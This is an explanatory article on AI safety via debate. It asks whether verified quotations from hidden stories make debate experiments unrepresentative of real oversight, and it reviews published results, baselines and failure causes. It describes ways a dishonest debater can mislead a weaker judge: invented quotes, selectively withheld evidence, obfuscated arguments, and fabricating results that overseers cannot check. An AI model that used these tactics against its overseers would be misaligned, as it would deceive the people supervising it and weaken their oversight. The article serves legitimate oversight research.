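# Does checking quotes against a source text make AI debate experiments unrepresentative of real oversight?

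## What did the quote-based debate experiments do and find?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable or less capable judge decides between them. Proponents hope that each side will expose the other's errors, so that the judge can reach answers they could not reach alone. Researchers have tested the idea since 2018. In the best-known experiments, the debaters have read a short story that the judge has not, and a computer program confirms to the judge which of the debaters' quotations really come from the story. Judges in those experiments did well. Critics doubt that the result carries over to questions about research, policy or anything else that no hidden text can settle. Their main concern is the program's checking of quotations.

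### Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If they cannot, training rewards answers that merely sound right. Scalable oversight refers to methods for people or weaker AI systems to supervise more knowledgeable or capable systems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) say such methods are needed because errors and harmful behaviour become harder to detect as tasks outgrow what human evaluators can assess.

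Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for this purpose. In their game, two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might propose Alaska and Bob might propose Bali. Alice says the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh both points without having thought of either. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

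Irving and colleagues' case for debate is partly mathematical. Debaters can narrow their disagreement until it concerns something the judge can settle unaided, so they need not lay out the whole argument for an answer. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep splitting the disputed half in this way until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With perfect play and a judge limited to polynomial-time calculations, debates can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. A judge who just checks one agent's proof can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class. Irving and colleagues offer this only as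 an analogy, but the debate about primes works because it ends with a fact the judge can check.

Experimenters usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. The experimenters commonly assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and the judge does not know when. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates the output of a model that may be lying skilfully. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use of a chatbot, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

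The judge-alone baseline is the judge's accuracy with no debater or adviser. Experiments need this comparison too, because an adviser who is wrong half the time can leave a judge less accurate than having no adviser. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without improving on the judge's unaided accuracy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede this about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and call consultancy a weak baseline.

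### Why the judge needs a handicap

In a debate experiment, the debaters must be more capable than the judge, or there is nothing to oversee. The experimenters must also know the right answer so that they can mark the judge's. The first requirement was hard to meet in 2018, when AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the agents information that the judge could not see, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", as they put it.

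Quote-based debate experiments create an information gap between debaters and judge by hiding information from the judge, who may be just as clever as the debaters. A capability gap is a difference in skill, reasoning or general knowledge, such as the one between a strong model and a weak model that both see the same question. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) judged that capability gaps are probably more relevant to the position overseers will eventually be in. Information gaps were easier to get working with the models available at the time.

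Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had found the same. When GPT-4 debated exam-style questions before a less capable judge, Claude 2, the debates did not improve Claude 2's answers. Models also tended to concede when they had to defend a plainly wrong answer, whereas a long story contains passages that seem to support either side. And a judge who knows something about the subject can ignore the debate and answer from memory, while one who has never seen the story has to rely on the debate.

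### A game with pixels

In the first design of this kind, Irving and colleagues showed two AI players an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but hid it from the judge, a small neural network. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They are called the honest and dishonest debaters because of the side each argued, whatever the debater believes. The players took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which chose between the two digits after six pixels, or four in a harder version. In an example that OpenAI published, the image is a 5, and the dishonest debater, Alice, reveals pixels along the bottom curve to make it look like a 6.

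Players could pick pixels to mislead, but they could not forge any. Irving and colleagues regarded this as essential because debate works only if the revealed material "cannot be a lie". For example, two people cannot usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody ever shows the coin.

The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. These win rates depended on a rule that the dishonest debater must name a false digit at the start. Without it, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The successful lies tended to be claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the stroke. They could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank where its stroke would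 run. Quotations have the same weakness, because a debater cannot prove that a line is missing from a story by quoting from it.

Irving and colleagues also informally tried a version with people, which shows more clearly why unforgeable evidence is so powerful. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue about it in ordinary language, and may each reveal one pixel in the whole debate. If Alice falsely claims that a certain spot is green, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he effectively concedes that the claim is true. Letting each debater reveal a single pixel therefore deters false claims even though most claims are never checked.

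### From pixels to stories

The story experiments replace the image with a text and the pixel with a quotation. Their questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both used its science-fiction stories, because nobody can work out what happens in an invented plot from knowledge of the real world. To get questions that were hard but had a clear answer, both groups kept only those that everyone with unlimited time to read the story had answered correctly and most people with 45 seconds to skim it had not. They then kept the right answer and the most tempting of the three wrong ones, and gave one to each debater.

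The debaters can read the whole story. The judge sees only the question, the two answers and what the debaters write, and a length limit stops the debaters from pasting in the whole story.

Hiding the text completely was a change from earlier practice. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran debates on QuALITY questions in which the judge could read the passage for 90 seconds. Those debates did not significantly improve accuracy. Michael and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results partly to the judges' brief access to the text and partly to the shorter debates, which stopped after one or two turns and did not let judges ask questions. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) interprets debate's weaker results with a visible passage as a sign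 that some of the gain in the hidden-text experiments comes from giving the judge evidence, and less of it from better checking.

In the quote tool that Khan and colleagues used, a debater marks a passage as a quotation, and a program checks whether it exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The program then tags the passage as verified or unverified. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified quotes in yellow. Khan and colleagues instructed judge models to trust only verified quotes, but had to rewrite the instruction because under the first wording the models treated both kinds as equally trustworthy. Radhakrishnan had used much the same tool and mentions that it tagged accidental copying errors as unverified, just as it did invented quotes.

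The program checks only whether the quoted words appear in the source text. In one sample argument from Khan and colleagues, a debater claims that the narrator of a story has no faith in a supposed alien called Gorb, and quotes the narrator's parting line, "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." The program can confirm that the line is in the story, but the judge has to decide whether it shows a lack of faith, and the opponent has to find any other passage that suggests a different reading.

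### Human debaters: 84% against 74%

Michael and colleagues used people as both debaters and judges. Their 19 participants, who took turns in the roles, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes, so two debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn, which made the totals per round the same as in debate.

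Judges gave a probability for each answer at the start and after every round. They could put questions to the debaters, and they decided when to stop. Their score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who says 95%, correctly, and stops at once scores about −0.07. The rule rewards judges for reporting what they really believe, and the penalty for length stops them from reading the story piece by piece.

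Judges were right after 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The difference is narrowly significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges). A change in participants may also have affected the comparison, because Michael and colleagues developed the consultancy condition only partway through the project, when the mix of participants had shifted. They did not test judges alone, but the judges' opening probabilities provide nearly the same baseline. These were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so judges started out more or less guessing, and their final accuracy was not far below an estimated ceiling of 92.5%.

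Judges saw little of the story, an average of 3.5% in debates and 5.8% in consultancies, and they did worse in consultancies despite seeing more. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has every reason to find that evidence, but not always the skill to do so. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed.

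Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right after 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful. In debates, GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated its own earlier quotes. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suspected that debate would do better than consultancy once models could argue and deceive as well as people do, but they could not tell from their data.

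### AI debaters: 88% and 76%

Khan and colleagues got a positive result with AI debaters, which earlier experiments had not. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 candidates for each argument, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, with both sides writing at the same time and using at most 150 words per argument. Consultants had the same quote tool and up to 300 words per round, so transcripts in both formats stayed within 900 words.

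Human judges chose the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when they answered alone. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% respectively. A model judge with the full story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly three fifths of the accuracy gap between model judges without the story and those with it. Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could interject between rounds (p = 0.048). Interjecting did not improve their accuracy.

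Consultants could verify quotations too, so the tool alone cannot explain the gap between debate and consultancy. A debate also has an opponent who can quote from the text. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of the consultancies that had misled human judges, and in 74% of them the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A judge who sees no contrary passage cannot tell whether the text contains none or the consultant is withholding one.

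The comparison with the judge-alone baseline is harder to interpret. Both human and model judges scored 28 points higher with debate than alone, but judges working alone saw neither arguments nor quotes, so the gain combines the benefit of hearing two sides with that of seeing verified quotes that contain parts of the answer. The human baseline is also rough because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions, while the debates and consultancies used 47 others. Khan and colleagues also report that judges grew more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, and that model judges grew less accurate when debaters had to argue without quotes.

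Researchers still use this design. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), debaters read a QuALITY passage that the judge cannot see. In the same year as Khan and colleagues' paper, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind objected that such experiments "artificially" limit the judge to short verified quotes from the text. They expected superhuman systems to differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and they wanted experiments in which the gap between debaters and judge came from differences like those. So they added mathematics, logic and science questions with no hidden article. Carro and colleagues also gave their debaters no privileged access to the answer and relied on a stronger model arguing before weaker models and human non-experts.

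## Why might a checkable source text make the results unrepresentative?

Kenton and colleagues argue that hiding an article from the judge "limits the ability to fully evaluate the qualitative advantages of debate predicted by theory". In an appendix, they also say they think the quote tool "may be unrealistic" as a model of people overseeing stronger systems. Their concern came from a test by Khan and colleagues in which verified quotes seemed to improve the judge's accuracy more than the debaters' arguments did.

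The experimenters raised much of this themselves. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which the debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Michael and colleagues warn that they tested only "a limited notion of expertise gap". *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) similarly interprets the published experiments as showing that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge does not, but does little without that advantage.

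Critics raise several objections that don't depend on one another. The quote tool stops the dishonest debater from inventing facts. A story is the final authority on questions about itself, which is true of few real documents. The judge lacks the text but may reason as well as the debaters. The experimenters kept only questions whose answers careful readers agreed on.

### What a liar could do without the tool

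Khan and colleagues concede that without the quote-checking tool a dishonest debater could "simply create an alternative narrative in which their answer is correct". In their debate about whether the narrator has faith in Gorb, a supposed alien, such a debater could invent a scene in which the narrator admits to having believed Gorb all along. The opponent would know that the story contains no such scene but could not prove it by quoting, so the judge would have only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

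With the tool, the judge can expect a verified quotation for a scene that important, and the claim looks doubtful if none appears. The tool therefore also deters lies that go unchecked, as the single pixel did in the photograph game. Kenton and colleagues reinforced this by telling debaters in the instructions that unverified passages would count against them, and that they should point out when an opponent had quoted nothing.

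Debaters tried to invent quotes. Khan and colleagues searched the debate transcripts for quotations of more than seven words that did not resemble anything in the story, and found more of them from the weaker debaters.

The quote-checking tool constrains both debaters, but it favors the honest one, because normally only the dishonest one needs to make anything up. Whether that help is unrealistic depends on what an overseer could check in practice. An AI system might claim that an experiment gave a certain result, or that a log recorded no errors. If the overseer can repeat the experiment or open the log, the system is in much the same position as a debater whose quotes are checked. Otherwise, it can make up the result or what the log recorded. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on checkable evidence, so they see the tool as a simple version of the checks that real overseers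 will have.

### A story settles its own questions

Verified quotes are strong evidence about a story because the author's words determine what happens in it. If the author writes that the captain sold the ship, then that happened, unless something else in the story gives readers a reason to doubt the narrator. The text is also complete, so no later witness or second account can contradict it. Michael and colleagues accordingly describe verified quotes as "ground-truth evidence".

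Outside fiction, a genuine quotation usually shows only that someone wrote the words. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a drug damages the liver. One quotes a trial report that found no damage, and the tool confirms that the sentence is in the report. The trial may still have been too short to reveal any damage, or the researchers may have overlooked it. The opponent quotes a second trial that did find damage, and the tool confirms that quotation too. The judge must then decide which trial to believe, and checking the quotations cannot help with that. There may also be a third trial that neither debater can quote because a company has kept it unpublished.

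Some real documents are closer to a story. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an AI system that writes a legal contract of several thousand pages. A second system finds a possible flaw in a few lines, and a person reads those lines and decides whether the flaw is real. The debaters are arguing about the contract itself, so a verified quotation settles its wording. But whether that wording would serve the client well may depend on facts outside the contract.

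Kenton and colleagues' own source texts differ in the same way. One of their tasks, BoolQ, uses yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, which can contain mistakes. Another, GPQA-extractive, uses very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and gives the debaters an expert's detailed explanation of the correct answer. The dishonest debater then has to find support in an explanation of why the other side is right. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the questions much simpler. It also gives the honest debater an explanation that nobody would have when overseeing a system beyond human ability, and an overseer who already had one and could trust it would hardly need the debate.

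Some knowledge is not in any document. Khan and colleagues note that models learn things in training that they cannot easily cite and that no particular tool can easily verify. Michael and colleagues worry similarly about knowledge that comes from many examples, such as an expert's intuition. Their judges needed to see only a few per cent of a story because a few passages usually decided the question. By contrast, a doctor's sense that a patient is about to get worse may come from thousands of earlier patients, and no short extract from those patients' records would convey it.

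### A judge who lacks only the story

Even with a perfect source text, these experiments would differ from the oversight of superhuman systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that hiding information does not weaken the judge's reasoning, whereas future systems will probably also reason and persuade better than their overseers. In the story experiments, a judge who sees the right passage can often work out what it means. A less able judge may see every relevant line and still not follow the argument. If two systems disagree about a long mathematical proof, for instance, the judge can already read all of it, and confirming that a debater copied line 40 correctly does not help a judge who cannot tell whether line 40 follows from line 39.

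The Google DeepMind paper also describes a tactic, called an obfuscated argument, that makes the judge's task hard in this way. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into many smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent cannot point to the error, so the judge has nothing specific to check. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in debates about physics puzzles.

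Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their own debates. One difference they mention is that their debaters could support claims with quotations, while debaters in the earlier physics debates, where the problem appeared, could not. But the physics debates also had a more rigid structure, deliberately tricky questions and no interaction with the judge, so the source text may not explain the difference in results.

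Judges of the story debates also started with no opinions about the answers. Michael and colleagues did not test debate on people with strong views, and they caution that it might work differently on political or ethical questions. Carro and colleagues, whose debates were about real science and technology, suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. If they are right, a hidden story is an unusually favourable test of debate, because judges lack most of the relevant information and have almost no existing beliefs to change.

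Kenton and colleagues suspect that the story questions also fail to test rebuttal, which is central to the case for debate. Khan and colleagues' model judges did no better when debates had more rounds, which suggests that the opening arguments often contained everything the judges could use. But the stories may not be the cause, because Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut their own debates from three rounds to one, and most of their tasks had no source text.

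There are also arguments for the information gap. Michael and colleagues think that hiding the text, rather than letting the judge skim it, better resembles judging systems that know far more than the judge does. The Google DeepMind paper grants that hiding information is a clear way to represent the reasons behind an AI system's answer that its overseer cannot see. It also criticizes the usual alternative, which is to use a weaker model as the judge. That model may reason too poorly to follow a debate, and the gap between two existing models may not resemble the gap between people and a superhuman system.

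Carro and colleagues used weaker models as some of their judges. They relied on benchmark scores to show that their debater was more capable, and they admit that the gap was narrow for some of those models. The story experiments therefore have no perfect replacement. Those experiments test whether debate can make up for missing knowledge, but they provide little evidence about whether it can make up for weaker reasoning.

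### Questions with agreed answers

Khan and colleagues kept only questions that careful readers got right and skimmers got wrong. They also required every careful reader to rate the question as answerable and unambiguous, and the question's writer to have marked the same answer the readers chose. For the human experiments, they also checked the questions by hand and removed any that made no sense with only two answers. They recommend using a dataset that allows this kind of filtering because it guards against debates on "unresolvable topics".

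Keeping only questions with agreed answers gives experimenters a reliable answer key, which is harder to get without a source text. Carro and colleagues, for example, wrote their own true and false statements, and no experts in the relevant fields checked them. But an overseer may most want help when experts disagree, the evidence is incomplete or the question is badly put, and this filter removes those cases.

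Some questions with doubtful answers got through anyway. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters how correct the official answer was. The debaters rated it completely arguable 10% of the time and more likely wrong than right another 3%. Judges were supposed to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked correct, so they sometimes had to work out what the writer had in mind.

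Someone who asks an AI system for advice has no answer key to guess at. Michael and colleagues point out that the right reading of an ambiguous question then depends on the person's situation, values and reasons for asking. The debaters would have to find these out, and a dishonest one might persuade the person to accept a reading that leads to a harmful answer, which a source text would not prevent.

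Khan and colleagues also selected the task. They moved to stories after failing with exam-style questions, so their main figures come from the setting where debate worked. Valentine, a co-author, considers the failures weak evidence against debate because the team tried for only a few weeks and did not train any models.

### When does checking quotes favour the truth?

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the tool and the text both matter. Let p be the probability that the text contains a strong quote for the true answer, and q the probability that it contains one for the false answer. Suppose that these are independent, and that the judge sides with a debater who has the only strong quote and otherwise guesses.

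The honest debater alone has a strong quote with probability p(1 − q). Both have one with probability pq, and neither has one with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The judge is right half the time in those last two cases, so the judge's overall accuracy is

p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the judge is right 70% of the time. Without the check, if both debaters can forge quotes freely, both always have a strong one, and accuracy falls to 50%. If only the dishonest debater is willing to forge, q rises to 1 while p stays at 0.9. A judge who still trusts quotes is then right 45% of the time, slightly less often than one who ignores them and tosses a coin.

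If quotes are checked but the text is equally likely to contain a strong quote for either answer (p = q), accuracy is 50%, even though every quote is genuine. Checking stops a dishonest debater from raising q by making up quotes, but it cannot make p larger than q. The judge benefits only if someone checks the quotes and the text is more likely to contain a strong quote for the correct answer.

The stories probably have a high p. Every careful reader picked the right answer after reading the text, so the text must contain good grounds for it, though a debater may not be able to quote them easily. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the honest debater chose quotes poorly, often missing one that would have clearly supported the right answer or disproved a rival claim. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes at all. The stories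 also have a substantial q, which is partly why Khan and colleagues recommend them.

The calculation leaves out anything the judge might learn from the arguments. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, both debaters have a strong quote in 45% of debates, and the judge guesses. If the arguments instead let the judge pick the right side in 80% of those debates, overall accuracy rises from 70% to 83.5%. An experiment with verified quotes can therefore also test how well debaters explain evidence and expose misreadings of it, and those skills could matter where no story is available.

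Real collections of documents may favour the wrong side. For example, a company's files on its own product might contain many reassuring memos and few test results. If the product is unsafe, the files could contain strong quotes for the false answer more often than for the true one. If the true answer has a strong quote 50% of the time (p = 0.5) and the false answer has one 90% of the time (q = 0.9), a judge who follows the quotes is right only 30% of the time, even though the tool has verified every quote.

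## How much of the judge's accuracy comes from the quotes?

Khan and colleagues tested the quotes in a story debate separately from the arguments around them. Debaters could write only quotes, only arguments, or both, as in the main experiment. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, and the judge could not see the story. The researchers ran the same comparison in consultancy.

In both formats, judges were most accurate when they saw only quotes, less accurate when they saw quotes and arguments, and least accurate when they saw only arguments. Khan and colleagues conclude that free text of any kind helps whoever is defending the wrong answer. They still kept the arguments in their main experiments because human judges find such debates more natural to read and because they resemble how people use language models.

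The calculation in the last section assumed instead that arguments help a judge who has seen strong quotes on both sides. With the same invented numbers (p = 0.9 and q = 0.5), a judge who follows the quotes and otherwise guesses is right 70% of the time. If the arguments mislead this judge when both sides have a strong quote, so that the right side wins only 40% of those debates, accuracy falls to 65.5%.

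The poor result for arguments alone supports the critics, but it is limited evidence about debates that never had a source text, because judges in most real debates would have some other way to evaluate the arguments. A judge of a mathematics debate can check some of the steps, and a judge of a policy debate can draw on some knowledge of the world. A judge who reads only arguments about an unseen story can do neither, and the honest debater cannot prove anything.

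The good result for quotes alone does not show that the quote tool works without debate, because two opposing debaters still chose the passages, and one could answer a misleading quote by quoting the line after it. This is similar to the original game with pixels, in which the players revealed evidence without commenting on it. Debaters who write no arguments may also have room for more quotes, which would show the judge more of the story.

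Arguments may also harm model judges' accuracy more than people's. In other tests, Khan and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and sometimes believed quotes that the tool had marked as unverified. They did not repeat the quotes-only test with human judges, but they surveyed the human judges partway through the project. Of the 21 judges, 16 replied, and 81% of those said they relied mostly on quotes when deciding. They may still have used the arguments, since a judge may need an argument to see why a quote matters.

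Quoting well also seems to have made debaters much more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, used mostly verified quotes. When Khan and colleagues had another model pick the most persuasive of several candidate arguments, the chosen arguments contained more verified quotes on average, whichever model had written them.

### Do rebuttals matter?

If rebuttals are useful, judges should do better in longer debates. Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds, and model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became clearly less accurate after the second round.

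Kenton and colleagues based their doubts about the story debates partly on this result and partly on the quotes-only test. Carro and colleagues repeated the wider objection to verified quotes and privileged access in October 2026.

Rebuttals have also failed to help in experiments without stories. Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds had no significant effect in their debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, on code and logic problems, removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect and a single independent critique gave the judge most of the benefit of a full debate.

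Khan and colleagues suspect that the dishonest debater grows more persuasive as a debate goes on, partly because the honest one fails to find the best quotes. But in their experiments, the model that rated candidate arguments for persuasiveness gave lower ratings to the dishonest debater's arguments in later rounds and higher ratings to the honest debater's. However, it rated each argument against a stock reply from the opponent ("My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong"), so the ratings don't show how a judge would respond to the real exchange.

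Some evidence suggests that people get more from rebuttals than models do. None of the judges in Khan and colleagues' survey said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges could stop a debate whenever they liked. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round. In another 8%, they had switched answers and stopped at once, before anyone could reply to the new reasoning. These figures would be more informative if they came with the share of correctly judged debates that ended just as early.

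### What the opponent adds

The main evidence that the judge's accuracy doesn't come only from the quotes is that judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though both had the same quote-checking tool. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants even revealed more of the text. They quoted an average of 402 new characters per round, against 362 for the two debaters together, and consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds, against 2.7 for debates. If accuracy depended only on how much verified text the judge saw, judges should have done better with consultants.

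Michael and colleagues also measured how much judges learned per round, using the probability they gave to the right answer. Going from 50% to 100% counts as one bit of information. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round in debates and 0.01 in consultancies. Their explanation is that a judge has little reason to believe a consultant's claims, so the consultant has to support them with a lot of quotes. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it, even if nobody quotes anything, and a count of quotes would miss this benefit of argument.

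Both groups read the transcripts of the cases that human judges got wrong and recorded the causes. The table shows four of these causes as percentages of the wrong judgments in each format. The columns don't add up to 100 because a wrong judgment could have several causes and the table omits some, such as a judge's mistaken intuition.

| Cause of the wrong judgment | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Michael and colleagues: debate |
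|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | – | 52% | – |
| Honest side used evidence poorly | 13% | 67% | 20% | 46% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | – | 26% | 0% | 21% |
| Judge overlooked or misread something in the transcript | 11% | 25% | 20% | 38% |

The table shows each cause only as a share of the errors, and judges made fewer errors in debates. Khan and colleagues' judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, and 74% of those errors, or about 16% of all consultancies, involved evidence that the judge could not extract. They were wrong in 12% of debates, and 67% of those errors, or about 8% of all debates, involved poor use of evidence by the honest debater. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues gives about 14% of consultancies and 7% of debates, though these figures come from only about 25 wrong judgments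 in each format. In both experiments, missing or badly chosen evidence led to a wrong answer about half as often in debates as in consultancies.

In a debate, an opponent who has read the story and wants to win is responsible for finding the missing passage. An honest debater may still overlook it or repeat an old quote instead of finding a new one. Both groups expect more skilled debaters to make fewer such mistakes, although Michael and colleagues warn that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

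The quote tool therefore cannot fully explain debate's success. But much of the opponent's help came from showing the judge a passage the other side had left out, and the judge could trust that passage because the tool had verified it. An opponent who knows of contrary evidence but cannot prove it is genuine may be much less useful.

### When the judge can open the story

Two experiments from 2022 measured what arguments add once the judge already has the relevant extracts from the text. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. The writers had up to 500 characters per argument and chose one to three short extracts from the text as support. They earned a bonus whenever a judge picked the answer they had argued for, and a larger one if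 that answer was wrong.

The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds for each question. They could open the whole passage, unlike judges in the later hidden-text experiments. Some saw only the passage, some also saw both sides' extracts, and some saw the extracts and the arguments. Clicking on an extract took the judge to its place in the passage, so judges could confirm that it was genuine and read the lines around it.

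Judges were more accurate when they saw extracts, but adding arguments did not improve their accuracy further. In about half the questions, the wrong answer was one that hurried readers had often chosen and that readers of the whole passage had most often named as the best decoy. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with extracts added, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions. Judges with extracts also finished sooner, after a median of 54 seconds instead of 69.

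In a follow-up survey, judges who said they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who had not. Reading the arguments made no such difference, and nearly a quarter of those surveyed said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the debates might have failed because they contained no rebuttals. Each writer argued for one answer without seeing the case for the other.

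Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers read the original arguments and wrote counter-arguments, to which they could add further extracts. The judges were 16 freelancers who had done best in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and again had access to the passage. They judged each question after the opening round and again after the counter-arguments. They could also abstain, and the pay made abstaining worthwhile if they were less than 60% sure.

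Judges who saw only the passage and extracts chose the right answer 74.8% of the time after the opening round, compared with 72.8% for those who also read the arguments. After the second round, the figures were 74.8% and 72.2%. The differences were not statistically significant. When Parrish and colleagues changed the pay so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

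Poorly written arguments do not seem to explain the result. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and each type averaged more than 7 out of 10. About nine in ten of the sampled counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer. But some of the questions may have been unsuitable because they asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers could be defended. The later experimenters tried to remove such questions by requiring readers to agree that each one had a clear answer.

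These experiments strengthen the critics' case in one respect. The best-known debate results compare judges who saw quotes and arguments with judges who saw neither, which makes debate look very helpful. When Parrish and colleagues gave all judges the evidence and only some of them the arguments, the advantage disappeared. Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison in their quotes-only test, with the story hidden, and the arguments made judges less accurate.

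But even the judges who saw no arguments had extracts chosen by two people with opposite aims. Choosing evidence against an opponent is also part of debate, and it may be the part that helped. The judges could also read around any extract, so an opponent had less to reveal. The 2022 results therefore show that genuine quotes are not enough to make arguments useful, but arguments might still help a judge who could not open the story.

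### A judge with a few fact-checks

Quote checking is an unusually clean form of verification. The debaters choose what to put forward, and the program checks every quote and rarely makes a mistake. An informal experiment from 2026 tried something messier. The experimenter used a language model to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, and prepared 106 questions about them. One asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economic position relative to its rival. Each question was meant to require several facts from the description and some judgment about what they implied together.

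Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question for three rounds. The judge was either the same model, which has 70 billion parameters, or one with 8 billion. Debaters could read the description but had no tool for certifying quotes. The judge could pick claims from the debate and have another copy of the 70B model check whether the description supported them. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not addressed".

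The table shows how often the judge sided with the dishonest debater.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

A few checks made both judges worse. The 70B judge gave 6 wrong answers with no checks, 28 with one check and 30 with two. Each figure for up to five checks comes from 318 judgments, with three debates on each question. With 20 checks the judge made no errors, but that figure comes from only 39 judgments. A judge with the 5.3% error rate seen at five checks would have about a 12% chance of getting all 39 right, so this result gives little support to the idea that enough checks make the judge perfect.

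The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of these debates for the 70B judge, the checker had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The checker replied "no" when it should have replied "not addressed", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

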